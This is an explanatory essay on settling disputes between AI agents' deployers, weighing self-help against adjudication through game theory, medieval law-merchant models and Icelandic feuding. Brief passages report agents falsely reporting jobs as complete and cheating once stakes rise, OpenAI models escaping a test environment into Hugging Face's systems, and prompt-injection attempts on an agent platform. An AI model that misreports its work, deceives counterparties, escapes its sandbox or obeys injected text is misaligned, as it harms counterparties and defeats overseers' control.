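# Should disputes between AI agents be settled by self-help or by central adjudication?

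## What a dispute between AI agents is and who could settle it

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that takes actions such as buying, negotiating or running code with little step-by-step human direction. Its deployer is the person or organisation that uses it and is legally responsible for it. When one deployer's agent harms another deployer, the injured party can respond in two broad ways. Self-help is a remedy the injured party carries out without first asking a court or other authority, such as refusing to pay, blocking the other agent or retaliating. Adjudication is a decision on the dispute by a third party, such as a judge, an arbitrator (a private judge whom both sides have agreed to obey) or the operator of an online marketplace.

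Strictly speaking, a dispute between AI agents is a dispute between their deployers. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* points out that an agent is software and can neither make its own agreements nor bear liability. Whether the law should ever let agents be parties in court is a separate question. An agent's actions can still bind the people behind it. Forty-nine US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on electronic contracts, which, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, suggests that purchases an agent makes for a consumer can be valid. A bad bargain between two agents can therefore cost a person or a company money.

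### What agents do for their deployers

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as working in a loop. The agent plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again, which lets it change course when something fails. Reid and colleagues also asked marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups what agents they were running in mid-2026. Most agents worked inside a single company, writing code, doing research or arranging schedules. Those that dealt with the public had narrow jobs, such as extracting information from submitted documents or answering customers from a handbook. Few companies had deliberately connected their agents to one another, let alone to another company's.

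Consumers have moved faster. In December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that a Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts its user connects. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and asks for approval before sensitive actions.

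Disputes with an agent on each side are, for now, a small part of a small market, though that market is growing fast. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a running count by a fraud-prevention firm, showed 197 times as many agent-placed orders in the week of Black Friday 2026 as in the previous year's peak season. That week, 80% of the agent orders Forter counted went through a store's ordinary web pages, so a buyer's agent often deals with a website that has no agent of its own. Agents completed only 0.4% of online retail transactions, according to *美国黑五消费* (25号观察, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the same shopping season. Wahba (2026) noted in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that only 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them.

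### How one agent can harm another's deployer

Broken bargains are the plainest case of a dispute between agents. Reid and colleagues note that an agent may report a job as complete when it is not, or deal honestly until the stakes are high and then cheat. They stress that the deployer may have intended neither, because an agent works out its negotiating strategy while it runs. In February 2026 an agent asked, in a post on an AI-only social network, what happens when one agent pays another for a service that never arrives. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces the post, titled *Agent Escrow Protocol—When Agents Need to Sue Each Other*. A bargain can also go wrong by mistake, as in the case that Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, where a sales agent sells a product for half its value.

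False data harms the buyer later, when the buyer relies on it. Agents can also cause harm without any falsehood, by overusing a shared service. Reid and colleagues describe a group of agents that share a daily allowance of calls to an online service. Each agent draws on it freely to help its own task, and the allowance runs out long before the reset, stalling even the agents that used little. Agents from many companies can overuse a website in the same way. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Cheq, a security firm that verifies shopping agents, recorded a hundredfold surge in agent traffic.

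Intrusion is more serious. In July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A cruder method is to plant text that an agent will read and treat as an instruction. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 such attempts in 72 hours on one social platform for agents. The last type is defamation, which legal scholars have feared for some time. Desai and Riedl give the example of a user who has an agent write 100,000 false posts about a politician and spread them over two weeks so that they seem to come from many people. A company could do the same to a competitor.

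Who can settle a dispute over these harms depends heavily on whether the parties already have a connection. A buyer and a seller share a contract, or at least a marketplace, whose terms can name a judge in advance. Reid and colleagues suggest terms that fix the arbitrators, the standard of evidence and a period for cancelling large commitments. The victim of an intrusion, however, may never have heard of the intruder. The main worry in *AI-on-AI Incidents*, a commentary from JAMS, a firm that sells arbitration and mediation, is that agents can cross between organisations that have no contract with each other.

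### A running example

Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent pays another company's selling agent $400 for a data set of 10,000 prices charged by competitors. A few days later, the retailer finds that 2,000 of the prices are false.

The case is invented, but its parts exist. Over the three months to the end of November, 18% of the agent orders on Forter's network were for between $200 and $500. Yellow's *Coinbase Launches Agentic.Market* reports that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, has opened a marketplace where agents buy data from providers including Bloomberg. OEC's *The Marketplace* sells data to people and agents, and lists whole data sets for a flat fee as "coming soon". Such sales often run on x402, a protocol that lets an agent pay in digital dollars when it requests something. The developer guide from Base, a blockchain network, presents it as an advantage that the agent and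 the provider have no further relationship once they have exchanged money for data, but this is a drawback for a dissatisfied buyer. These payments are instant and final, which *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) calls something "commerce cannot tolerate".

On a simple reckoning the retailer has overpaid by $80, though it may have lost much more if it set its own prices by the false ones. It has plenty of options:

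- It can withhold the next payment, or take $80 off it, if it buys from the seller regularly.
- It can block the seller's agent and buy elsewhere.
- It can post a warning for other buyers, and risk a defamation claim if it is wrong.
- It can send the seller false data in return, or flood its service with requests.
- It can break into the seller's systems and disable the agent.
- It can complain to the marketplace and ask for a refund or a suspension.
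- It can file a claim with an arbitrator or a court.

Every option except the last two is self-help, but of very different kinds. Blocking the seller only shields the retailer. Flooding or disabling the seller's agent is a countermeasure, meaning self-help that goes beyond shielding oneself and harms the other side. Filing a claim over $80 would make little sense if it took a lawyer, but cheaper forums are appearing. Forkast describes one, the Internet Court, that uses 1,001 AI validators to resolve cases for less than $1.50 each.

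### Finding out, deciding and enforcing

Settling the retailer's complaint requires finding out what happened, deciding who is in the right, and enforcing the result. Enforcement means making a decision or a right effective, whoever does it, and is separate from deciding. A retailer that uses self-help does all three itself, while a court that awards $80 has not completed enforcement until the money is paid.

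*RAILS* (De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) divides the work more finely, into six questions about any transaction that involves an agent: whether the agent was allowed to act, what it did, whether that satisfied the obligation, who or what caused any failure, what the loss was, and what consequence follows. The paper argues that existing systems answer these questions piecemeal, and that an answer to one does not supply the others. For example, a valid payment proves that money moved, but it is no evidence that the 10,000 prices were true.

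Finding out what happened is hard. The retailer can check a sample of prices against another source, but the seller may reply that the prices were correct on the day or came from somebody else's agent. Attribution, which means establishing which agent and which deployer caused a harm, is harder when agents work in chains. Srinivasan (2026) describes one company's agent handing work to a second company's, which calls on a third's. No human chose that combination, and the harm may come from the way the three interact. The records are also scattered. When an agent buys a shirt that its user had asked it only to find, each company involved can verify only the part of the transaction it sees (Fortune, 2026). A bill before the US Senate, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents with authority to act for a user to keep real-time records. That would help, but the seller would still supply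 its own log, and JAMS notes that the party best able to explain an incident has every incentive to describe it favourably.

Whoever decides a dispute needs a standard to judge it by. *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, from AAA-ICDR, another large arbitration body, warns that it may be unclear what an agent agreed to, on whose authority, under what terms and under which jurisdiction. If no person read the terms, somebody has to work out afterwards whether the seller promised accurate prices or only a file of prices.

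Enforcement is also difficult. No one can simply reverse an x402 payment, and a ban works only if the seller cannot return under another name. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that reputation systems also depend on lasting identities.

### Five arrangements between self-help and courts

Societies and marketplaces can divide these jobs between the injured party and others in many ways. Five arrangements cover most of the range.

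| Arrangement | Who decides | Who enforces | What the retailer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted self-help | The injured party | The injured party | Anything in its power, including disabling the seller's agent |
| Limited self-help | The injured party, subject to review afterwards | The injured party | Block the seller and withhold $80, then justify both if the seller complains |
| Licensed self-help | The injured party, with an authority's permission beforehand | The injured party | Get the marketplace's permission to cut off the seller's agent, then do it |
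| Decision enforced by participants | A third party | The other participants | Win a ruling and rely on other buyers to shun the seller until it refunds $80 |
| Decision enforced by the authority | A third party | The third party's own machinery | Win a ruling, after which the marketplace takes $80 from the seller's deposit |

Self-help and courts are only the first and last rows of the table, and much of what deployers do today falls between them. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that Amazon blocks outside shopping agents. This is limited self-help, because Amazon acts without asking permission but anyone who thinks the blocking is unlawful can sue. A marketplace can publish each seller's record and leave punishment to buyers, or it can impose the punishment itself by automatically suspending a seller's agent.

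Designers of agent commerce have mostly aimed at the last row. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes holding the buyer's money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically, and releasing it on proof that the seller has done the job. Deciding and enforcing then become a single step. This works for a computation whose result a program can check. It would not have helped the retailer, because a program that confirms a file arrived cannot tell from the file whether the prices in it are true.

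*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a scheme that leaves more room for argument. The agent doing the work first puts up a stake. The work counts as good unless the customer objects within a set period and posts a matching bond. If software cannot resolve the objection, a panel of human experts or AI agents rules on it, and the contract releases or confiscates the money. An error discovered after the period ends harms only the seller's reputation, so a retailer that found its 2,000 false prices too late would again have to rely on other buyers. The panel may also be open to corruption. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, examines schemes in which a third-party agent approves the work before the money moves, and finds that a seller could bribe the evaluator, flood the pool of evaluators with false identities, or secretly be the evaluator.

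### Three tests

Three tests apply to each arrangement. The first is escalation, or whether the arrangement makes conflict grow. If the retailer withholds $80, the seller may refund it, or may cut off the retailer's data and provoke a worse response. The second is enforcement capacity, or whether anyone can enforce the result in practice against a seller who may be abroad, anonymous or insolvent. The third is legitimacy, or whether those bound by an authority believe it has the right to decide, and so comply without force. A seller who thinks the marketplace always sides with buyers may obey one ruling and leave before the next.

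People had to choose between self-help and adjudication long before AI agents existed. Most societies gave up feuds and duels and narrowed what a victim may do alone, so the history of private violence is the longest record of a move from self-help towards adjudication. The analogy needs testing because an agent has no body to injure and no kin to avenge it, can run in thousands of copies at once, and can come back under a new name. The things that provoked or restrained people may therefore not affect it.

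## What game theory says about retaliation and judges

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It gives its players only options, payoffs and some knowledge of the past, and does not assume they have bodies or kin. A result in game theory can therefore apply to software as well as people, if the software meets that result's assumptions.

### How the threat of retaliation sustains cooperation

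The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* gives the usual payoffs in euros. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does, so two players who meet once both defect and earn 1 each instead of 3. The retailer would cooperate by paying in full, and the data seller by supplying true prices.

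Retaliation becomes possible when the same players meet repeatedly. Tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, won a computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, while a player who always cooperates earns 3 every round. Let δ be the weight a player gives to the next round relative to this one, which is lower if the next round is far off or may never come. Permanent defection is worse than cooperation if δ is above one half. Defecting every other round earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worse than cooperation if δ is above two thirds. Above two thirds, the threat of retaliation is enough to keep both players cooperating, so neither has to retaliate.

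### What mistakes do to tit-for-tat

All this assumes that nobody makes a mistake. Suppose instead that each player does the opposite of what it intended in 1% of its moves, and that one of them defects by accident. In the next round the victim copies the defection, while the other player copies the victim's earlier cooperation. They keep taking turns to defect until another mistake either restores cooperation or leaves both defecting. The outcome is worse if the players move alternately rather than simultaneously. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) points out that one mistaken defection then makes both players defect until the next mistake.

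When two players both use tit-for-tat, mutual cooperation leads to more cooperation, mutual defection leads to more defection, and after a one-sided defection they swap roles each round. No outcome is favored over the others, so players who make random mistakes spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes in the long run. One can check this with the table of transition probabilities in *Chaos and unpredictability in evolution of cooperation in continuous time* (2017). Their average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4, or 2.25, instead of the 3 they would get from constant cooperation. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* notes that two players who chose by tossing a coin would do equally well. A lower error rate delays the decline to this average but does not raise it.

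The faster two players interact, the sooner one of them makes a mistake. If each player errs in 1% of rounds, a mistake occurs in about 2% of rounds, so the first comes after about 50 rounds. That takes nearly a year for two companies that deal once a week, but only a twentieth of a second for two agents that make 1,000 exchanges a second.

Harsher retaliation makes things worse. A strategy called grim trigger answers a single defection by never cooperating again. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) simulated it against a strategy of limited retaliation, with error rates of 2%, 10% and 30%. Limited retaliation's advantage grew with the error rate. Grim trigger's payoff also fell steeply as games grew longer, while limited retaliation's stayed fairly stable. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, which covers software agents that learn to play such games,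 likewise describes grim trigger as highly sensitive to false signals of defection.

The usual repair is generosity. A generous tit-for-tat player always rewards cooperation but forgives some defections at random. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed in 1992 that it should forgive with probability

g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

where T is the payoff for defecting alone (5), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for cooperating alone (0). The two terms come to 1/3 and 1/2, so the player should forgive one defection in three.

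One term prevents a partner from gaining by a single defection, and the other by permanent defection. A partner who defects once gains 2 immediately but has a two-in-three chance of losing 3 in the next round, an expected loss of 2. A single defection therefore breaks even when the chance of forgiveness is one third, and would produce a net gain if forgiveness were any more likely.

*The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) proves that generous strategies of this type return to mutual cooperation after an error. With these payoffs, the return takes three rounds on average, and at a 1% error rate two generous players earn about 2.97 a round. But a partner who always defects earns 2.33 a round from a generous player, compared with 1 from a strict one, and the generous player earns only 0.67. A retailer should forgive an occasional bad delivery, but it also needs to be able to stop buying from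 the supplier.

### Striking the wrong party

In these games each player at least knows who defected. The retailer may not, because the false prices could have come from somebody further up the chain. A simple inequality, offered here as an illustration, describes when striking back is worth it for everyone taken together:

pB > (1 − p)H + c

Here p is the probability that the retailer has the right culprit, B is the gain from stopping or deterring that culprit, H is the harm if the target is innocent, and c is the cost of striking.

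Suppose the retailer is considering disabling the selling agent. Stopping a real cheat would save the retailer's customers $500, disabling an innocent agent would cost its owner $1,500, and the attack itself costs $20. If the retailer is 70% sure the agent is cheating, the expected gain is $350 and the expected cost is $470 ($450 for the risk of disabling an innocent agent, plus $20 for the attack), so it should hold back. It would need to be more than 76% sure to justify the attack.

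The retailer may decide differently, because somebody else bears the $1,500. Even if it counts only the $80 it would save itself, it gains from attacking whenever it is more than 25% sure. Between 25% and 76%, an attack benefits the retailer but leaves the group as a whole worse off. A rule that made the retailer pay for harm to innocent targets would remove most of this temptation.

Self-help can also produce too little punishment. If the attack cost $100, a retailer with $80 at stake would not carry it out, even if it were certain of the culprit and other customers stood to gain $420. Blocking is a much safer remedy, because a mistake does little harm. If a block costs the retailer $1, saves $80 when the seller is guilty and costs the seller $30 in lost profit when it is innocent, about 28% certainty of guilt is enough for blocking to do more good than harm on average.

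The inequality does not account for how an innocent target responds. If the target retaliates, H has to include the whole exchange that follows, which raises the required certainty further.

### A judge who cannot force anyone to pay

Tit-for-tat works only between partners who meet again, and many traders never do. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) prove in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* that a community of traders who rarely meet can still sustain honest trade if each trader punishes anyone who cheated in the previous round, whoever the victim was. To do this, traders must know how their current partner behaved in that round. In a large market they usually don't, and if no two traders ever meet twice and nobody knows anyone's history, everyone cheats at every opportunity.

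The article takes its remedy from the law merchant, the body of commercial rules that medieval European merchants are said to have applied through private judges. In the model a judge keeps records and hears disputes but has no power to seize goods or jail anyone. Each trade goes through six steps:

1. Before dealing, each trader can pay a fee, Q, to ask whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
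2. The two traders deal, honestly or not.
3. Either can appeal to the judge at a cost, C, but only if they paid for the query.
4. If one was honest and the other cheated, the judge awards the honest trader damages, J.
5. The cheat pays or refuses.
6. The judge puts any unpaid judgment on permanent record.

Traders deal honestly only when both have made the query and neither has an unpaid judgment. Otherwise each plays "cheat", which amounts to an honest trader refusing the deal. To see whether anyone would gain by breaking these rules, let honest trade earn each side 1, let cheating an honest partner earn α, which is more than 1, and let f(J) be what paying damages of J really costs the payer, including any loss in transferring the money. The system holds together if and only if

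(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)]

The left side is the value of all future trade after query fees. A cheat pays the penalty as long as it is less than this value, because refusing means losing that trade for ever. The right side means that the penalty has to exceed the extra profit from cheating, and that the award has to be worth the cost of an appeal, or victims would not appeal. Traders pay for the query because without it they cannot appeal, so their partners would cheat them.

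In the retailer's case, suppose an honest sale earns the seller $50, false prices add $80, a query costs $1 and δ is 0.9. Future trade is then worth $49 × 9, or $441. Any penalty from $80 to $441 will deter the seller but still be one the seller would pay, provided the retailer's share covers the cost of complaining.

The system can work despite considerable friction. In the hardest case that Milgrom and colleagues list, cheating is seven times as profitable as honesty, a query takes a third of the profit from a trade, an appeal costs as much as three honest trades earn, and half of any payment is lost on the way. Honest trade still survives when δ is 0.9, but only just. When the system works, no one appeals, so the only running cost is the query fee.

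The judge in this version is always right and always honest. Milgrom and colleagues also consider a judge who demands a bribe from a trader and threatens to report a false unpaid judgment if the trader refuses. Traders can resist if each expects that paying once will lead to the same demand for ever. They then refuse and take their business away for that round, so the judge loses a fee. This defence holds only if α is no more than 1 + (1 − Q)(2δ − 1)/(1 − δ). In the hardest case above, the limit is 6.33, below the 7 that cheating earns, so a system that just survives with an honest judge lacks this defence against an extortionate one. The article leaves open the more awkward problem of a trader with a bad record who pays the judge to hide it.

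The model is weaker as history. Its main example is the Champagne fairs, the great international markets of the 12th and 13th centuries. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public institutions, not private ones, enforced contracts there. Truth on the Market's *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, a review of the article, mentions research doubting that the law merchant ever existed as a legal code. Even Milgrom and colleagues report that the fairs controlled who came and went, and locked up merchants caught cheating. This history doesn't affect the mathematics, but it makes the fairs poor evidence that a judge can manage without force.

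States eventually took over. By the model's reasoning, they did so because they were cheaper, since traders don't have to pay to check every partner when an authority can seize property.

### Why weak and strong parties might both want a court

The judge in that model deals with traders who can only refuse to trade. *Feuding, arbitration, and the emergence of an independent judiciary* (Broman and Vanberg, 2022) considers parties who can fight. A feud is a series of retaliatory acts between groups under shared rules. The prospect of violence deters people from exploiting one another, which makes cooperation possible without a state. Two problems of credible commitment limit this deterrence, and they affect both weak and strong parties.

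When a small company deals with a large one, neither the small company's threats nor the large company's promises may be credible. The small company threatens to retaliate if it is cheated, but the large company ignores the threat because retaliating would cost the small company more than it could recover. The large company promises to deal fairly, but it could break the promise and win any fight that followed, so small companies don't believe it and stay away.

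Arbitration can help even if the arbitrator cannot coerce anyone. Broman and Vanberg argue that it supplies information that makes the wronged party's threat to feud more credible. Suppose retaliating costs a victim $60 and saves it $80 if it has the right culprit. If the victim is 60% certain, its expected saving is only $48, so the threat is not credible. A ruling that raises its certainty to 90% raises the expected saving to $72, which makes the threat credible. A ruling that clears the accused makes retaliation less worthwhile and so prevents a needless fight. However, a victim too weak to fight gains little from proof that it is right.

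When a court can enforce its rulings, the outcome of a dispute no longer depends on who would win a fight. Broman and Vanberg conclude that this change can benefit everyone, and illustrate it with the Imperial Chamber Court of the Holy Roman Empire. The weak have an obvious reason to want such a court, and the strong should want it too if they gain more from new trade and lower fighting costs than they lose by giving up exploitation. Suppose a large company makes $100 a year by bullying small ones, but spends $40 doing so and loses $90 of business because others avoid it. Under a court, it would be $30 better off before court fees. If bullying brought in $150, the company would resist the court because it would be $20 worse off.

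The balance of strength therefore matters a great deal, but models of this kind usually take it as given. In *Arbitration in Anarchy*, Ferejohn, Ginsburg and Holden (2020) criticized earlier work for never explaining how strong and weak types emerge. This gap matters for escalation because, if a forum's settlements follow what each side could have won by force, both sides have a reason to arm before they go to it.

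### When a group should appoint an enforcer

Economists call it community enforcement when ordinary members of a group punish a cheat, usually by refusing to deal with them, and specialised enforcement when punishment is someone's job. Which works better depends partly on the size of the trading world. *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement* (Dixit, 2003) models traders who mostly meet their neighbours and mostly hear news about them, though distant trades would be more profitable. Everyone stays honest without outside enforcement only if the world is small. Outside enforcement costs money and is worth having only if the world is large. Worlds of middling size do worst, because they are too large for news about cheats to keep everyone honest and too small to justify the cost of outside enforcement. The market in which AI agents trade with each other is still a tiny part of online retail,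 and may well be of that middling size.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky ask which arrangement sustains the most cooperation, which is a slightly different question. In the basic model of *Sustaining Cooperation* (2020), a group can keep all its members as producers, who stop cooperating for good if anyone shirks, or it can make one member an enforcer who punishes shirkers. Punishing takes effort, but the enforcer does it because everyone would otherwise stop cooperating.

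As a rough example, suppose the cooperation of others is worth 10 a round and the discount factor δ is 0.9. If the only threat is a general breakdown of cooperation, a producer will put at most 9 a round into cooperating. An enforcer who would otherwise lose all future cooperation, worth 90, will put up to 90 into a single punishment. If each unit of the enforcer's effort hurts the offender by at least one unit, fear of that punishment can support far more cooperation than fear of a breakdown.

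Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that if punishment is effective enough, the best arrangement is for the enforcer to punish an offender once, as hard as possible, while everyone else carries on as before. Adding a boycott would backfire, since it would reduce the future cooperation that gives the enforcer a reason to act. If punishment is less effective, the group does better when members also withdraw some cooperation. Appointing an enforcer, rather than having everyone produce, sustains more cooperation if members are patient enough, the group is large enough or punishment is effective enough.

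An enforcer also limits the damage from mistakes. When a whole community punishes, one mistake can set off a general breakdown, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite accounts of small transgressions in Somalia that grew into major feuds. With an enforcer, a breakdown occurs only if a producer makes a mistake and the enforcer then responds wrongly. If each errs 1% of the time, the chance falls from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand. This is the formal argument for central enforcement that applies most directly to fast software.

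Enforcers strong enough to punish cheats can also rob the people they protect. *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement* (Mohlin, Rigos and Weidenholzer, 2023) models enforcers who tax producers and police each other through a reputation system. An enforcer who fails to punish a producer for cheating, or who attacks an enforcer in good standing, becomes a legitimate target for the others. Honest enforcement can last if enforcers lose much more by fighting each other than by gathering information and punishing producers, and if punishment hurts producers enough.

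Honest enforcement may still never emerge, because the same model always has another stable state in which enforcers never punish and always attack each other. Mohlin and colleagues simulated two sets of costs and benefits that both met the conditions for honest enforcement. Cooperation dominated under one set, but defection dominated under the other, in which cooperation had higher costs and lower benefits.

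Masten and Prufer (2014), who build on Dixit's model, find that communities and courts complement each other because they tend to support cooperation in different types of transaction. They also find that the existence of courts weakens the community's own enforcement. If a market builds a court and the court fails, the market's members may therefore find it hard to go back to boycotts.

### One body classifies, everyone enforces

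A community can also split the work, with a central body ruling on what counts as wrong and ordinary members doing the punishing. Hadfield and Weingast's *What is Law?* (2012) models two buyers who pay the same seller in advance. The seller can sometimes save money by delivering something worse than it promised. One buyer's boycott is too weak to deter this, but a boycott by both is enough. If the price is $400, honest data costs the seller $220 to produce, and the discount factor δ is 0.9, then cheating one buyer saves $220. That is more than the $162 the seller loses in today's terms if only that buyer withholds its next order, but less than the $324 it loses if both buyers do.

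But the buyers may disagree about what counts as a wrong. One thinks prices two days old are fine, the other considers them worthless, and neither can fully explain its standard to anyone else. They need a public body whose rulings both can predict. Each will then join a boycott over a wrong done to the other, because staying out would signal that the rules no longer suit it. The other buyer would then abandon the rules too, and both would lose their protection.

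Hadfield and Weingast use this to explain why law tends to have certain features. The rules must be general enough to protect both buyers, or one of them will not take part. They must be stable, so that people can use a boycott today to help predict what will happen later. The process must be open, so that buyers with unusual needs can raise them. Nobody in the model cares about fairness for its own sake. These features, usually associated with legitimacy, survive because enforcement depends on the people the rules protect.

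A drawback is that if two buyers are enough for an effective boycott, the rules need not protect a third. Hadfield and Weingast give the example of a law that recognizes a wrong only when the victim belongs to an elite. Similarly, a data marketplace that relied on its ten largest buyers to shun bad sellers would have little reason to hear a small buyer's complaint. The model also excludes accusations that a buyer believes to be false.

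### Which assumptions fit software agents

These models fit well when agents' dealings are recorded. Medieval traders had to pay someone to ask about a stranger, whereas an agent can look up a record automatically before each deal. A lower query fee makes honest trade more valuable and allows larger penalties. But the models assume that someone can tell from the evidence who cheated, and a seller's own log is not enough to establish whether its prices were true.

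Frequent trade raises the discount factor δ, so an agent with a lasting identity has more to lose by cheating. But mistakes also happen sooner, and a judge may be far too slow to stop the retaliation that follows. At 1,000 exchanges a second, about 86 million more exchanges would take place while a judge took one day to rule. Agents would need settings that forgive some mistakes, or an automatic pause, long before the ruling.

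Judgments are harder to enforce when traders can get new identities cheaply. Milgrom and colleagues assume that a trader who refuses to pay a judgment loses all future trade, worth $441 in the example. But a seller that can open a new account for $10 loses only $10 by refusing, so it will never pay an $80 judgment. The marketplace would have to demand a deposit of at least $80 or tie each agent to a deployer it can identify. Even then, a seller could cheat in one marketplace and keep a clean record in another. Milgrom and colleagues describe the same weakness in small medieval fairs, where a merchant could cheat once and return to Champagne in good standing. Dixit's *Two-Tier Market Institutions* models a possible answer, in which a monitor in each small market detects cheating and a council of monitors passes the news to all the others.

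Copying creates a different problem for the models, which treat each agent as a separate player. A deployer that runs a thousand copies of an agent can stage a boycott by itself, or supply a thousand witnesses that should count as one. Copies may also make the same mistakes. The calculation that put the chance of a general breakdown at one in ten thousand assumes that the producer and the enforcer err independently. If both run on the same model and misread the same log, the enforcer may confirm the producer's error, and the chance could again be close to one in a hundred.

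## How feuding worked and how courts replaced it

Feuds had rules about whom each side could strike, how hard, and how the violence could end. Lindow notes in *Bloodfeud and Scandinavian Mythology* that these rules were highly developed but unwritten.

### The rules of a feud

Liability was collective, so if a man killed a neighbour, the neighbour's kin could take revenge on the killer's brother or cousin, even one who had nothing to do with the killing. The best-known study of this practice in medieval Iceland is Miller's *Bloodtaking and Peacemaking*. According to Dunn's (2016) summary of the book, *Fjorn's Notes on Bloodtaking and Peacemaking*, avengers considered honor, balance and strategy when choosing a target, and might pass over the killer for a more respected relative. Collective liability gave every family a reason to restrain its own hotheads. It also made attribution easier,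 since an avenger needed to know only which family the killer came from. A deployer that answers for every copy of its agent is in a similar position to such a family, except that it chose to run the copies.

In Iceland, women, children and the elderly were off limits, and nobody was supposed to fight on church grounds. Killing a popular man was unwise, because it could turn the community against the avenger.

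Both sides kept score and took turns. A death called for another of equal or greater value, and Miller describes the resulting paradox: nobody could get even without doing more harm than they had suffered. A small bias is enough to make reprisals escalate. If each side values its own losses 10% more highly than its opponent does, and repays them in full by its own reckoning, the tenth reprisal will be about two and a half times as severe as the original wrong.

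Compensation could end a feud. The offender's side paid the victim's side to give up its revenge. Tempers were still high when this had to be arranged, so mediators usually began by seeking a truce that would last until the parties could meet or an arbitrator could rule.

### Courts without police in Iceland

From about 930 until it submitted to Norway in 1262–64, Iceland had elaborate courts but no king or police. Its only paid official was the Lawspeaker, who recited the law. Power lay with the chieftains, 48 of whom sat in the law-making council. Each independent farmer followed a chieftain and expected protection in return.

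Gogłoza (2020), in *Adjudication of Disputes in the Icelandic Commonwealth*, reconstructs court procedure from the surviving lawbooks. A wounded man had to report the attack to the five nearest uninvolved householders before the third sunrise. A killer had twelve hours to announce the killing at the first house where he would be safe from the victim's relatives. If he kept quiet, the law treated him as a murderer and he could no longer plead self-defence. This rule dealt with attribution, which is very difficult between AI agents, by making it riskier for a killer to stay silent than to confess.

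The case then went to a court of 36 judges, appointed by the chieftains. At least 31 had to agree, and if they split, the case went on appeal to a higher court. The judges decided only whether the accused had committed the act. Intent rarely mattered, and under the lawbooks no harm was to be treated as an accident. The law fixed the penalty, which was a fine, three years' exile, or full outlawry, which allowed anyone to kill the offender.

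The winner then had to enforce the verdict himself, so an Icelandic judgment was close to a licence for self-help. It was still useful, because Dunn notes that having an enemy outlawed was much less risky than taking blood vengeance, and that the prosecutor received half of the outlaw's property after the outlaw's wife's share was set aside. Outlaws also had a reason to help with enforcement, since one who killed three other outlaws could go free.

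A poor farmer had little hope of enforcing a claim against a chieftain, but he could transfer it to somebody stronger, who took over the case and often kept the compensation. The economist David Friedman emphasized this in a 1979 article, *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law*. If victims can sell their claims to someone able to collect, attacking the weak is no longer safe. Similarly, a retailer that sold its $80 claim to a large data buyer for $20 would recover something, and the data seller would face an opponent it could not ignore.

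Gogłoza agrees that transferring claims left almost nobody defenceless, but finds that the stronger party nearly always dictated the terms. In some sagas, powerful men use violence to make victims hand over their claims. In *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*, Gogłoza (2018) criticises writers who treat Iceland as a free market in law. The system also left many people out. In the early 12th century, about 4,560 farmers had full political rights in a population of some 60,000. Labourers had to follow their master's chieftain, and the law did not punish people who castrated or killed a healthy adult with no fixed home.

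The lawbooks may make the system look better than it was. McSweeney (2014) calls them a work of fiction in *Law and Fiction in Medieval Iceland*. Their writers worked after the Norwegian takeover and, McSweeney argues, selected older laws to present the lost commonwealth as a time of freedom and equality. The books are therefore better evidence of what Icelanders thought a court should do than of how often killers actually went to the nearest farm and confessed.

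### Why the strong preferred arbitration

Two equally powerful chieftains could each ignore a judgment won by the other. Sigurðsson, in *The Role of Arbitration in the Settlement of Disputes in Iceland*, finds that such chieftains used lawsuits to put pressure on opponents and that arbitration settled almost all major disputes. Chieftains sat as arbitrators in about three-quarters of the arbitrated cases he studied. Before a case began, the parties usually agreed on the type of penalty, often ruling out exile or the loss of land, so each side knew the worst penalty it could face. The arbitrators then weighed one side's injuries against the other's and set a payment for the difference.

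One such case began around 1180, when the wife of a chieftain named Páll tried to gouge out the eye of another chieftain, Hvamm-Sturla, and wounded him in the face. Mediators persuaded the two sides to let Sturla name his own award, a courtesy he was expected to answer with a moderate demand. He asked for the equivalent of 240 cows. Páll refused and turned to Jón Loptsson, the most powerful chieftain in the country, who made Sturla lower his demand. Jón then became a valuable friend to Sturla, offering to foster his son and giving him gifts, and the award came down to 30 cows.

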